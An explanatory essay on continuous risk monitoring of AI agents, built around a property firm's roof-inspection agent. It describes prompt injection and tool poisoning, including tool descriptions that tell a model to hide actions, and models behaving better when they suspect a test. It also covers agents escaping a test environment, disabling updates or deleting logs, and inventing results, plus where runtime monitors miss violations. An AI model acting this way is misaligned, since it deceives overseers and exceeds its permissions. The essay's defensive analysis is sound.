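# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI agents as a way of assessing risk

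## What an agent system depends on and how its risk is assessed

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human intervention. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read data or act on another system, for example to search a mailbox or change a calendar. Organisations usually assess an agent's risk before deploying it, as they would for other software, and then approve or reject it. But an agent works through services that other people run, and those people can change the services after the agent is approved. Continuous monitoring is an attempt to keep the risk assessment up to date while the agent is in use. It has three main forms: observing the agent's actions as it works (runtime monitoring), recording what it relies on (dependency mapping) and checking the tools connected to it (integration audit).

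### The parts of an agent system

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot move a calendar entry by itself. Another program, the application, sends it text, reads the output and carries out whatever action the output names. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), describes this work as a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates the record of what has happened. The loop repeats until the goal is met, the budget runs out or the model refuses.

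A hypothetical property firm gives its site managers an agent. Each time the model runs, the application gives it the firm's written standing instructions, which cover who may ask for what and which bookings the agent may change. The application also keeps a memory, made up of notes from earlier conversations that it feeds back to the model later. The agent has tools for weather forecasts, the firm's documents and the calendar. Its credentials are an access token that lets it edit the calendar without anyone typing a password. It reads outside data, because contractors wrote many of the documents. It can also pass work to a second agent that handles the firm's email.

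A manager asks the agent to move Thursday's roof inspection if rain is likely, and to tell the contractor. The application fetches the manager's notes from the memory store and sends them, with the standing instructions, the list of tools and the request, to the company that hosts the model. The model outputs a call to the weather tool. The application passes the call to a weather server run by a small outside developer, and that server queries a forecasting service. The forecast shows that rain is likely. The model then outputs a search of the document store for the contract, to check the notice period, and the text of the contract is added to the conversation. Next, the agent calls the calendar provider, with the token, to move the inspection to Monday. The application then hands a short brief to the email agent, which sends a message through the mail provider.

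The manager has used one chat window, but the request has passed through eight services outside the application, including the forecasting service, which the firm has probably never heard of. Each of the eight is a dependency, meaning a component or service that the system needs in order to work, and so is every software library they load. Engineers call the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, tool calls and results a trace.

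### How an agent finds and calls a tool

An integration is a connection that lets an agent use an outside tool, service or data source. Many integrations now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The project's official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application that a person uses. It contains one client for each server, and each client maintains the connection to its server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the same machine as the host or on someone else's.

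The client requests a list of tools from the server. The reply gives each tool's name, a title for display, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs it accepts. The overview's example is a weather tool that takes a location and, optionally, a choice of units. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry that the model can access. When the model's output calls the weather tool with "San Francisco" as the location, the host intercepts the call, routes it to the right server and adds the reply to the conversation.

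The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening handshake and the session between client and server, so each request now carries its own version and capability details. Tool lists include a hint about how long a client may reuse them. For remote servers, the tool's name is also sent in a header, so a gateway (a checkpoint that network traffic passes through) can use it to authorise a call without opening the message. Older accounts in which a server registers its tools once, at connection, are out of date.

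The tool description has stayed the same, and it matters more for security than any of these changes. A language model has to read what a tool is for before it can choose one. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build applications, therefore insert the description word for word into the model's context, the text it works from. The protocol doesn't limit the description's length or content. The model also receives the tool's name and schema, which the server's author writes too, so *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) slightly overstates the description's role when it says the model chooses a tool on the description alone. In the roof example, a sentence by the weather developer enters the same context as the firm's instructions and the manager's request, and nothing in the protocol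 forces the model to give it less weight.

### Instructions in the wrong place, and tools that change

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the model treats as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. In the direct form, an attacker types the text to the agent. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in something the agent will later read, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. For example, a firm could give its agent a contractor's document as a source of information, and the model could follow a line in it addressed to the assistant. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The agent would do so with the firm's credentials, which makes it what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program that can be manipulated into using its permissions for someone who lacks them.

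In tool poisoning, an attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. The user may never look at that text, but the model reads it whenever the application loads it, even if no one needs the tool. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the public MCP registry, lists signs that an auditor can search for, including wording that overrides earlier instructions or tells the model to hide its actions from the user.

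A tool server can change after it passes a review. In silent drift, what the server advertises changes while its name and identifiers stay the same, as when somebody rewrites a description or points the server's entry at a different host. Silent drift does not necessarily involve bad intent. When a server that was harmless at first later becomes hostile, researchers call it a rug pull. Drift is hard to track because the registry, a public catalogue where anyone can publish a server, does not keep versions of tool definitions. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the registry's 72,606 version records.

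A tool's behavior can also change while everything recorded about it stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers, eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their ordinary variation. Three were weather tools with legitimate new content. Three others changed after a reinstall at the same version number, because a component they load accepts a wide range of versions of another library. The seventh, which recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, went from 0.10 to 1.00 on the study's measure of difference within 55 days, again with no change in the recorded version. Sixteen servers are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the results show that an unchanged version number is weak evidence that a tool still behaves as it did.

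Changes to registry descriptions are concentrated in a small share of servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked these descriptions over 89 days. Among servers with at least ten intervals of observation, three-quarters never changed their descriptions, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. These figures cover only advertised descriptions, so they don't show how often the servers' behaviour changes.

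### Approval at one time

A conventional risk assessment starts by listing assets, the things worth protecting. For an agent, Dehghantanha includes the data it can reach, the credentials it holds, the machines it runs on and the integrity of its behaviour. The assessor then lists threats to those assets. For the property firm, these would include a stranger who sends the agent a deceptive request, a contractor who plants text in a document, and an attacker who takes over the weather server. The assessor rates each threat's likelihood and impact, sometimes as numbers to multiply but more often as low, moderate or high on a grid. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026 from five countries, adds reversibility as a third factor for agents' actions.

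Suppose the assessor rates a takeover of the weather server as unlikely and its impact as moderate, because the agent can edit the calendar. The manager responsible can then reduce the risk (for example, by requiring a person to confirm each calendar change), transfer it by contract or insurance, accept it, or reject it by leaving out the weather tool. Once the manager signs off, the agent goes into service. If nobody revises the assessment as the system changes, it is a static risk assessment.

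US federal agencies faced this problem long before AI agents. A 2002 law required them to assess their security controls (technical or organisational safeguards) as often as the risk warranted, and at least once a year. In 2011 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to continuous monitoring, Special Publication 800-137. In *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) observe that a system is first authorised on evidence from one point in time, but the system and its surroundings keep changing. They define continuous monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support an organisation's risk decisions.

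According to a footnote, "continuous" in that definition means that organisations assess controls and risks "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions", and data collection, however frequent, happens at discrete intervals. Dempsey and colleagues call it impractical to assess every aspect of every control at all times, and they allow sampling where resources are short. NIST's later catalogue of controls keeps this meaning. Its monitoring entry, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7* page reproduces, adds that different types of control may need different frequencies.

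How often the firm needs to check therefore depends on what it is deciding. To decide whether a particular email may leave, it has to check that email before it is sent. To decide whether to keep using the weather server, a weekly comparison of its tool list might be enough. MCP has a notice for changed tool lists, but a client receives it only on request, and the Model Context Protocol overview describes delivery as best effort and advises clients to poll as well. The server's own software also triggers the notice, so a developer who wanted to conceal a change could choose not to send one.

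### What monitoring, mapping and auditing each produce

Runtime monitoring uses as much of the trace as the monitor can get: the request, the calls with their arguments, the results, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. It produces flags, blocked actions or a log from which someone can later explain what happened. What a monitor can detect depends heavily on where it runs. One inside the application can compare the calendar call with the manager's request. A gateway that reads only the tool's name cannot distinguish moving an inspection from deleting one if the same tool does both. Neither has access to what the weather server does on its own machine. The Model Context Protocol specification for tools recommends, but does not strictly require, that clients log tool use for audit and that a person be able to deny any call.

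Dependency mapping uses configuration files, tool lists, software manifests, permission grants and records of past calls to produce an inventory or a graph. For the property firm, it would show that the agent relies on the weather server, that the weather server relies on the forecasting service, and that the calendar token permits edits across the whole firm. The map is useful even if no action has gone wrong, because the firm can use it to identify which agents to check when it learns that a service has a weakness.

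An integration audit directly examines a connected tool's code, description, permissions or live behaviour and produces a list of findings. For Kraishan's census, a scanner searched registry records and public source code for 14,353 servers, using 31 text patterns in eight classes of weakness. It produced 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers. Kraishan never ran the servers, but this kind of scan can find flaws that nobody has triggered yet. *ProbeID* replays requests and compares what tools return, so it needs no access to the code and can detect changes that do not alter the published record.

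To turn these outputs into a risk assessment, somebody has to judge how likely harm is and how bad it would be. For example, the monitor might correctly flag that the email agent has written to an address outside the firm. The address may be the contractor's and the message exactly what the manager wanted, or the address may belong to a stranger and the attachment may be the contract. The firm can automate part of this judgement with a rule that blocks certain messages, but somebody still has to decide which messages the rule should block.

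Dempsey and colleagues give an older example of the same step, in which a check finds that an organisation's equipment inventory is inaccurate. Staff may have ignored the procedure for connecting devices, the inventory software may be faulty, or the organisation may be under attack. The observation is the same in all three cases, but the right response ranges from training staff to disconnecting a machine. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* therefore includes analysis and response among the expected outcomes of monitoring, along with renewed decisions on whether a system may keep operating.

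The census gives each server a severity score by adding up weights for the classes of weakness present (5 for a high-severity class, 3 for a medium one and 1 for a low one). A server with one high and one medium class scores 8 whether it runs on a hobbyist's laptop or beside a hospital's patient records. The score leaves out how likely an attack is and what the agent could reach, so Kraishan calls a scanner's output "a risk indicator, not a verdict". Dempsey and colleagues similarly worried that dashboards could create a false sense of security if nobody kept checking that the measures were still relevant. Likewise, a week without alerts should lower the firm's estimate of the risk of a given harm only if the monitor would probably have flagged that harm had it happened.

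## Why a one-time risk assessment goes out of date

The property firm's manager approved the agent based on what the assessor knew that week. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives many reasons why such a judgement might go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with two government security agencies from the United States and one each from Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

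The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks come from the permissions an agent holds. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets the agent up, such as which outside components it connects and how well it separates agents from one another. Behaviour risks come from agents acting in ways nobody intended, either because they misread a goal or an attacker manipulates them. Structural risks come from the links among agents, tools and the outside world. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to work out afterwards what caused an action and who is responsible for it.

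The reasons an approval might stop being valid are spread across all five categories rather than forming one of their own. It helps to consider them separately because some are much stronger than others and they call for different remedies.

All of this is expert reasoning. The agencies illustrate each category with an invented scenario and do not measure how often such events happen. Academic research does little to fill this gap. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers relevant to validating agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour but only 14 about validity over time. They did not grade the papers, so the counts show only how much attention each topic gets.

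### Changes that affect any connected software

If the weather developer sells the server to another company in March, the firm's January assessment describes a supplier that is no longer involved. The agencies list other ways outside components can go wrong: attackers publish tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, developers introduce weaknesses through faulty configuration, and tools load new packages while they run. They add that a compromised component can be very difficult to detect because so little of what happens inside an agent system is visible.

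Ordinary software also depends on outsiders, as when a payroll program calls a bank's interface, but smaller changes can affect an agent. Rewriting the documentation of the bank's interface has no effect on the payroll program until a programmer acts on the new text. When somebody rewrites a tool's description, however, the model receives the new text as soon as the application reloads the tool list, and it may act differently even though no code has changed.

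The argument is weaker for tools that the firm runs on its own machines. The agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions, and a firm that installs one version and refuses updates has removed most of the problem, though *ProbeID* found three tools that behaved differently after a reinstall at the same version number. The firm can't freeze the version of a tool that runs on a remote server, so it has to keep checking the server or do without it.

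Permissions also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate design and configuration risks with a scenario in which an organisation has an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation connects an outside supplier's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions, it can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check for every request. The agent is also poorly isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them, reading data and manipulating payments.

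Little of this damage comes from the passage of time. The organisation granted too much access, reused an old decision and failed to keep its agents apart, and only the reuse is a matter of timing. If the component could have reached only a diary, the attacker would have gained access only to that diary, however old the decision was. The scenario therefore supports narrow permissions at least as well as it supports monitoring. A monitor might even have missed the attack, because the calls came through an approved component under a valid permission. The audit logs in the guidance's procurement scenario look legitimate for the same reason.

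A risk assessment can go out of date even without an attacker. In January, the property firm's shared calendar contains little besides inspections. In June, the personnel department starts booking disciplinary meetings in it. The agent's token hasn't changed, but it now gives access to details of those meetings, which the assessor didn't have in mind.

The agencies recommend using credentials that expire when a job is done and checking identity and authorisation at each request. These measures would have stopped the reuse of old decisions in the support scenario, but they wouldn't help with the calendar, where the token is still valid and somebody has to check again what it gives access to. Both measures apply equally to ordinary software, such as a payroll program. Programmers have known for decades that a program is open to attack if it checks a permission at one moment and relies on the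 answer later.

### What is different about agents

A payroll program normally produces the same payslip from the same data, but an AI agent may act differently each time it receives the same request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this to chance in the model's output, differences in the other text the model is given, and changes in the agent's surroundings. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that a test can therefore pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system. When a test fails, the developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, chance, or a temporary fault in an outside service.

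Randomness alone does not make an assessment go out of date. A roulette wheel is random, but an inspection in January can still be accurate in June if nobody has tampered with the wheel. Randomness does, however, make a small number of tests unlikely to reveal rare failures. If an agent mishandles one request in 200, twenty test runs will show no failures about 90% of the time. At a thousand requests a week, the same agent will fail about five times a week. The firm could discover this by running many more tests before deployment or by monitoring real use afterwards. Monitoring supplies the extra runs at no further cost, but the failures it finds happen on real requests.

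The other causes, unlike randomness, make an assessment go out of date. The agent adds notes to its memory after the tests, and the documents and forecasts it reads change daily. Mirto and colleagues also separate the two problems. They address randomness by describing how much variation is acceptable, and drift through memory, updates and changing workflows by gathering new evidence after deployment.

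Agents also decide which tools to use and in what order. An assessor can work out what an ordinary program can do next by reading its code, but an agent's sequence of steps doesn't exist until the model produces it. With ten tools there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, before counting the different inputs each call could have, and an eleventh tool raises the number to 161,051. Real runs are longer. Huo and colleagues note that agents working on software problems often take more than 40 steps. They also report that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough.

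The agencies worry that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated and turn minor errors into major ones. In one of their examples, an agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates because they require a restart. In another, an agent that installs patches can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. Someone asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it, even though that person isn't authorized to delete logs.

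In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described how OpenAI tested several models on a benchmark of hacking ability. To get the answers, the models left their test environment, in part through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, an online library for AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict this sort of activity, so the case is weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do the same. But no reviewer could have listed that route in advance, because the software's users did not know about the flaw.

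The assessor doesn't need to list the sequences if a limit on the tools rules out the harm, for as long as that limit holds. For example, if none of the tools can send anything outside the firm, no order of calls can leak a contract. But the roof agent has to read contracts and pass messages for contractors to the email agent, and a rule against either would make it useless. Whether a message gives away something confidential depends on its contents, so a person or program has to look at the message itself, which the firm can't do in January.

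Agents may also come to rely on one another after each has passed its own review. In the agencies' scenario for structural risks, a small flaw in coordination makes planning, retrieval and execution agents hand vague tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, and others accept them as true. One agent selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions into the system, and the problem spreads to a neighbouring agent and to confidential data.

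The story is weak evidence because it needs half a dozen things to go wrong in turn, and the agencies don't indicate how likely any of them is. The reasoning behind it is stronger. Suppose another team at the property firm builds a billing agent that reads the calendar and sends an invoice after each inspection. If the roof agent now moves an inspection by mistake, a customer gets a wrong bill. The roof agent hasn't changed, but its impact rating is out of date because it still treats a calendar error as a moderate nuisance.

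Conventional systems also build up reliance in this way, but they usually exchange data in fixed formats, so a program will reject a date in the wrong form. Agents pass each other ordinary sentences, and an invented sentence looks like any other. Watching the roof agent's actions would not reveal the new reliance. The firm would need dependency mapping to keep an up-to-date record of which agents read what.

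### Models that suspect a test

The arguments so far mostly concern assessments that were reasonable when they were made. But if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the assessment is wrong from the start.

The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute reported the findings of one pre-release test in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

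*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's own audit of the same model. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way this shifted the model's choices, or by how much.

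In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 an artificial task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, with a line chosen because it had looked the most telling in earlier tests, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an openly labelled test could put a model's rate of misconduct at about a fifth of its true value.

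Earlier software could also detect tests. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Engineers had written that rule deliberately, so investigators could hope to find it in the code. Nobody writes such a rule into a language model, so if a model behaves differently when tested, there may be no line of code that explains why.

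The firm can justify trusting only what it observes in real use only if the model can distinguish real use from a test. If Mythos 5.2 also treats ordinary office work as a possible test, it may behave as well there as it did in the laboratory, and the laboratory result would still hold. If it can distinguish the two, records from real use would show any change in its behavior. The 96% figure can't show which is the case, because every run behind it was a test.

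### What to do before deployment and after it

Conventional assessment remains useful even as its findings go out of date. Threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), least privilege (giving each agent only the permissions its task requires) and tests before release limit what the agent can do. They also provide a baseline for monitoring, which can flag unusual behaviour only if somebody has recorded the agent's usual behaviour.

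The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners agree, since most of their recommendations concern the design, development and deployment of agents rather than their operation. They want organisations to model threats realistically, attack their own agents in isolated test environments, check that outside components come from trusted sources, and widen an agent's access in stages. In its July notice, the Directorate asks for both checks on third-party tools before deployment and continuous monitoring of agents' behaviour, decisions and tool use.

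Limits also take effect faster than human monitoring. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. If the roof agent has no permission to delete calendar entries, a deletion attempted at three in the morning fails even with nobody on duty. An alert at that hour helps only if it also triggers a pause or if the firm can reverse the action later that morning.

The reply assumes a decent baseline, however. The agencies themselves write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar qualities. Developers have to simulate faults to test how an agent copes when a tool stops responding or changes the format of its inputs, but the software kits for building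 agents rarely make this possible. A firm may therefore approve its agent without having seen how it handles some of the changes most likely to occur after approval.

The agencies advise operators of deployed agents to monitor internal processes as well as inputs and outputs, and to record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Operators should also log changes to identities and privileges and audit them regularly for drift, which is directly relevant to stale permissions. Before an agent acts, they should check that its current objectives match an approved specification. Monitoring should trigger an alert or pause when an agent breaks a rule, departs from its recorded normal behaviour, or does something different from what it said it would do. The agencies also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's own reports with the system's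 logs, and combining automated analysis with human review. Agents should be unable to alter the logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them.

This is a sensible list of things to watch, but as a plan it leaves most of the decisions open. The agencies call for "continuous" monitoring and "regular" audits without suggesting an interval, and they don't rank the measures or estimate what each would catch. They also want comprehensive logs that include the model's internal reasoning, yet they warn elsewhere that such logs become very large, repetitive and hard to extract anything useful from. A small property firm with one agent could not do everything the agencies recommend, and would get little help from the guidance in choosing what to leave out.

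The guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk deadlines to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting job applications and scoring credit as examples of high-risk uses, so the monitoring requirement probably wouldn't cover an agent that moves roof inspections.

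The agencies' firmest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and, until standards mature, assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility ahead of efficiency. On the day of approval, the property firm could follow that advice without any monitoring. But it would still have to notice when a task was no longer low-risk, as happened with the roof agent's task once the billing agent began to read the calendar.

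## What a runtime monitor can and cannot decide in principle

Before the property firm can monitor its roof agent, it has to state its requirements in a form that a monitor can check. The record of the agent's actions is enough to decide only some requirements, and a better monitor reading the same record could not decide the rest. Security researchers worked out much of the distinction between these two kinds of requirement around 2000, for ordinary software.

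### Checking a trace against a rule

Runtime verification checks a system's trace, step by step, against a written rule about what may happen and in what order. Order matters because, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an injected instruction can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of tool calls that are each ordinary. A filter that judges each call separately can't detect the problem when the roof agent opens a contract and then messages the email agent, because both actions are part of the roof agent's job.

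Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, describe how to monitor systems of several agents. Each step produces a record of which agent acted, in what role, what it did, what came back and what evidence it relied on. These records are checked against rules called contracts. A step contract covers a single record, for example whether this agent may use this tool, and a trace contract covers everything up to the current step. They have not yet reported any tests, so the framework's performance is unknown.

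One of their sample contracts requires a verification step shortly before any call with side effects, meaning a call that changes something outside the agent. "Shortly" means within the last *h* steps, and the operator chooses *h*. Suppose the firm sets *h* to 3, and that verification means a separate program checks the requester's authority and the contract's notice period. The roof agent might then produce this trace:

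| Step | Action | Steps since verification | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the contract | none yet | allow (no side effects) |
| 2 | Verify the requested change | 0 | allow |
| 3 | Fetch the forecast | 1 | allow (no side effects) |
| 4 | Move the inspection to Monday | 2 | allow |
| 5 | Reread the manager's notes | 3 | allow (no side effects) |
| 6 | Ask the email agent to tell the contractor | 4 | block |

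To do this, the monitor only needs to store the number of steps since the last verification. In the design by Paduraru and colleagues, it can also rewrite an action instead of blocking it, for instance by turning the message at step 6 into a request for a person's approval.

The manager did ask for that message, though, and the monitor stopped it only because the agent looked something up first. The rule can also allow actions that should be stopped. If the agent had verified the move and then cancelled a different inspection two steps later, the monitor would have allowed the cancellation, because the rule doesn't require the verification to concern the same action.

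### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that follow a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows in a finite stretch of a single run.

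The proof has three parts. The monitor sees only one run, so whether that run obeys the policy must not depend on other runs. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a forbidden state on the assumption that later steps will correct it. Finally, the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, because otherwise it would never stop that run.

The verification rule qualifies because nothing the agent does after step 6 could undo the breach. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor for it has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks every message in the second. The firm could enforce this rule perfectly, but the rule would prevent the roof agent from doing its job.

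The firm might also want every moved inspection to be followed, eventually, by a message to the contractor. No finite trace breaks this rule, because the message could always come next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies Schneider's result to gates, which are monitors that hold an agent's tool call until they have approved or blocked it. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could withhold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate has to decide when the agent proposes the payment, and it can't recall the money afterwards.

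Adding a deadline to the rule lets a monitor detect a violation. If the contractor must hear within an hour, the monitor can report at 61 minutes that the agent has broken the rule. But Schneider notes that halting a program doesn't stop the clock, so a monitor that can only halt the agent can't prevent the breach. If the limit were ten steps instead of an hour, halting the agent would technically prevent a breach because it would never take an eleventh step, but the contractor still wouldn't have heard.

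Rules about information flow fall outside the theorem for a different reason. Suppose one of the disciplinary hearings in the shared calendar is on Friday, and the roof agent offers the contractor Monday. The hearing influenced the message only if the agent would have offered Friday without it, and the trace could be identical either way. To find out, the firm would have to compare this run with one that never happened. Researchers call requirements that relate several runs hyperproperties, and *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) gives forbidden information flows as an example.

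Schneider observes that in practice monitors enforce a stricter rule that implies the one people want. The firm could forbid messages to outsiders once the agent has read a personnel entry. That would prevent this leak, but the agent reads the shared calendar for almost every task, so the rule would block nearly all its messages to outsiders, including harmless ones. The firm would do better to move the hearings to a calendar that the agent can't open.

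### What the monitor receives, stores and can stop

To reach the upper limit set by the theorem, a monitor must observe every relevant step, have enough memory, be protected from interference and be able to stop the program in time. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) works out what these conditions mean for AI agents and provides AgenticRV, software that connects different kinds of monitor to the same agent.

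If a rule allows one history and forbids another, a monitor that cannot tell them apart cannot judge both correctly. It can reject both to be safe, but then it blocks legitimate work.

Ferrando demonstrated this with a workflow in which approvals took place in one system and incident reports were sent through MCP. Each report needed approval for its own incident. The monitors were tested on eight requests to send a report, six of which broke a rule. With the full record, they made no mistakes. Without the incident numbers, they allowed a report on one incident to be sent using an approval for another. With only the MCP events, they blocked both legitimate reports because the approvals were recorded elsewhere. Eight constructed requests can't establish an error rate, but they show that the same rule can wrongly allow or wrongly block an action, depending on what information the monitor receives.

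A monitor can also miscount steps when events are left out of the log. If the firm's log omitted lookups, the message at step 6 would come two steps after the verification instead of four, and the monitor would allow it. Ferrando also requires evidence of approval to come from a program the firm trusts, so a model's statement that the manager has approved a change doesn't count.

The rule determines what a monitor must store. The verification rule needs one number, while a daily limit on payments to each recipient needs a running total for every recipient. Ferrando also separates attempts from completed actions. If a monitor treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation, it may reject every later request, even valid ones. But if it clears its memory after each block, it might lose the record that someone had withdrawn an approval. It should keep the history and check only whether the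 current request is permitted.

Finally, the monitor has to act in time. Ferrando proves that blocking prevents all unsafe effects if four conditions hold together:

- Every action with an effect passes through a checkpoint.
- The system handles actions one at a time, so that each check takes account of what has really happened.
- The monitor rejects every unsafe action before its release.
- A rejection, or a breakdown of the monitor, actually stops the action.

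The second condition is easy to break by accident. With a total limit of £1,000, two payments of £600 that arrive together could both pass, because each is within the limit when the monitor checks it. The fourth condition requires the firm to decide whether calls go through when the monitor crashes. If they do, the agent keeps working without protection, and if they don't, a fault in the monitor stops the agent.

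The third condition cannot be met for many of the rules firms care about. A program can add up payments exactly, but deciding whether an email contains confidential information takes judgement, and both people and models get it wrong. Ray shows that for any given information there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, and that no combination of judges using the same information can beat it.

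Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose one action in a hundred is a violation, the judge misses a tenth of violations, and the errors are independent. Over 50 actions, the chance that at least one violation goes undetected is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^50, or about 5%.

An evaluator can't fully predict from past traces how well a gate that blocks an agent's actions will perform, because the agent may try something else after being blocked. Ray ran 389 tasks both with and without such a gate. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and five succeeded only when it was present.

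### Work that never reaches the trace

If another company runs the email agent, the firm's trace contains the brief that the roof agent sends and any reply, but not the steps the email agent takes in between. Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, is designed to work this way. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that agents can cooperate without disclosing their memory, logic or tools, and lists this as a privacy benefit.

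Ferrando's software can hold back an outgoing task and record the updates and results that come back, but it can't record or stop what the remote agent does in the meantime. It also can't record or stop what the weather server does, so the server could keep a list of the firm's sites without changing the trace.

Other gaps are on the firm's own machines, where the firm can address them. Many agents have a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. The trace may show a single command even if that command starts several other programs. *AgentSight* (2025) records programs' calls to the operating system and their use of the network, so it also captures what those other programs do. It then has to link these low-level events to what the agent was trying to achieve.

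A firm can also change the agent's tools to make them easier to monitor. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a copy of a confidential file unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. With separate tools for copying and writing files, a monitor can apply the rule exactly. With a general shell tool, it receives only the text of each command and can only approximate the rule. Before AI agents existed, Schneider described the same difficulty with a ban on sending messages, which works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including those deep in the system. Narrower tools give the monitor better information but let the agent do less.

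The firm can't see what happens inside the other company using software installed on its own machines. This limit is practical rather than logical, because the other company could hand over its logs. The firm would need a contract that requires this, and would then have to trust that the logs are complete.

### Rare attacks and false alerts

Even when a monitor has a complete trace, nearly all of its alerts can be false. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a few dozen computers that logs a million records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records come from intrusions.

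Suppose 20 of 1,000,000 records are harmful, and a detector flags all 20. If it also flags one harmless record in 100,000, it produces about 10 false alerts, so 20 of its 30 alerts are correct, a precision of two-thirds. If it instead flags one harmless record in 1,000, it still classifies 99.9% of harmless records correctly, but it produces about 1,000 false alerts, and only about 2% of its alerts are correct.

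In general, if *p* is the share of records that belong to intrusions, *d* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* its false positive rate, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p*, the share of records that are intrusion records, is 0.00002, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. A detector that misses 30% of intrusion records still has a precision of 58% if it wrongly flags only one in 100,000 benign records.

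Axelsson took the figure of ten records per intrusion from an earlier study of system logs, but the figure of two intrusions a day was an educated guess. The calculation also assumes that the detector classifies each record separately and that one false positive rate fits all harmless records, but a new, harmless task might set off hundreds of false alerts at once.

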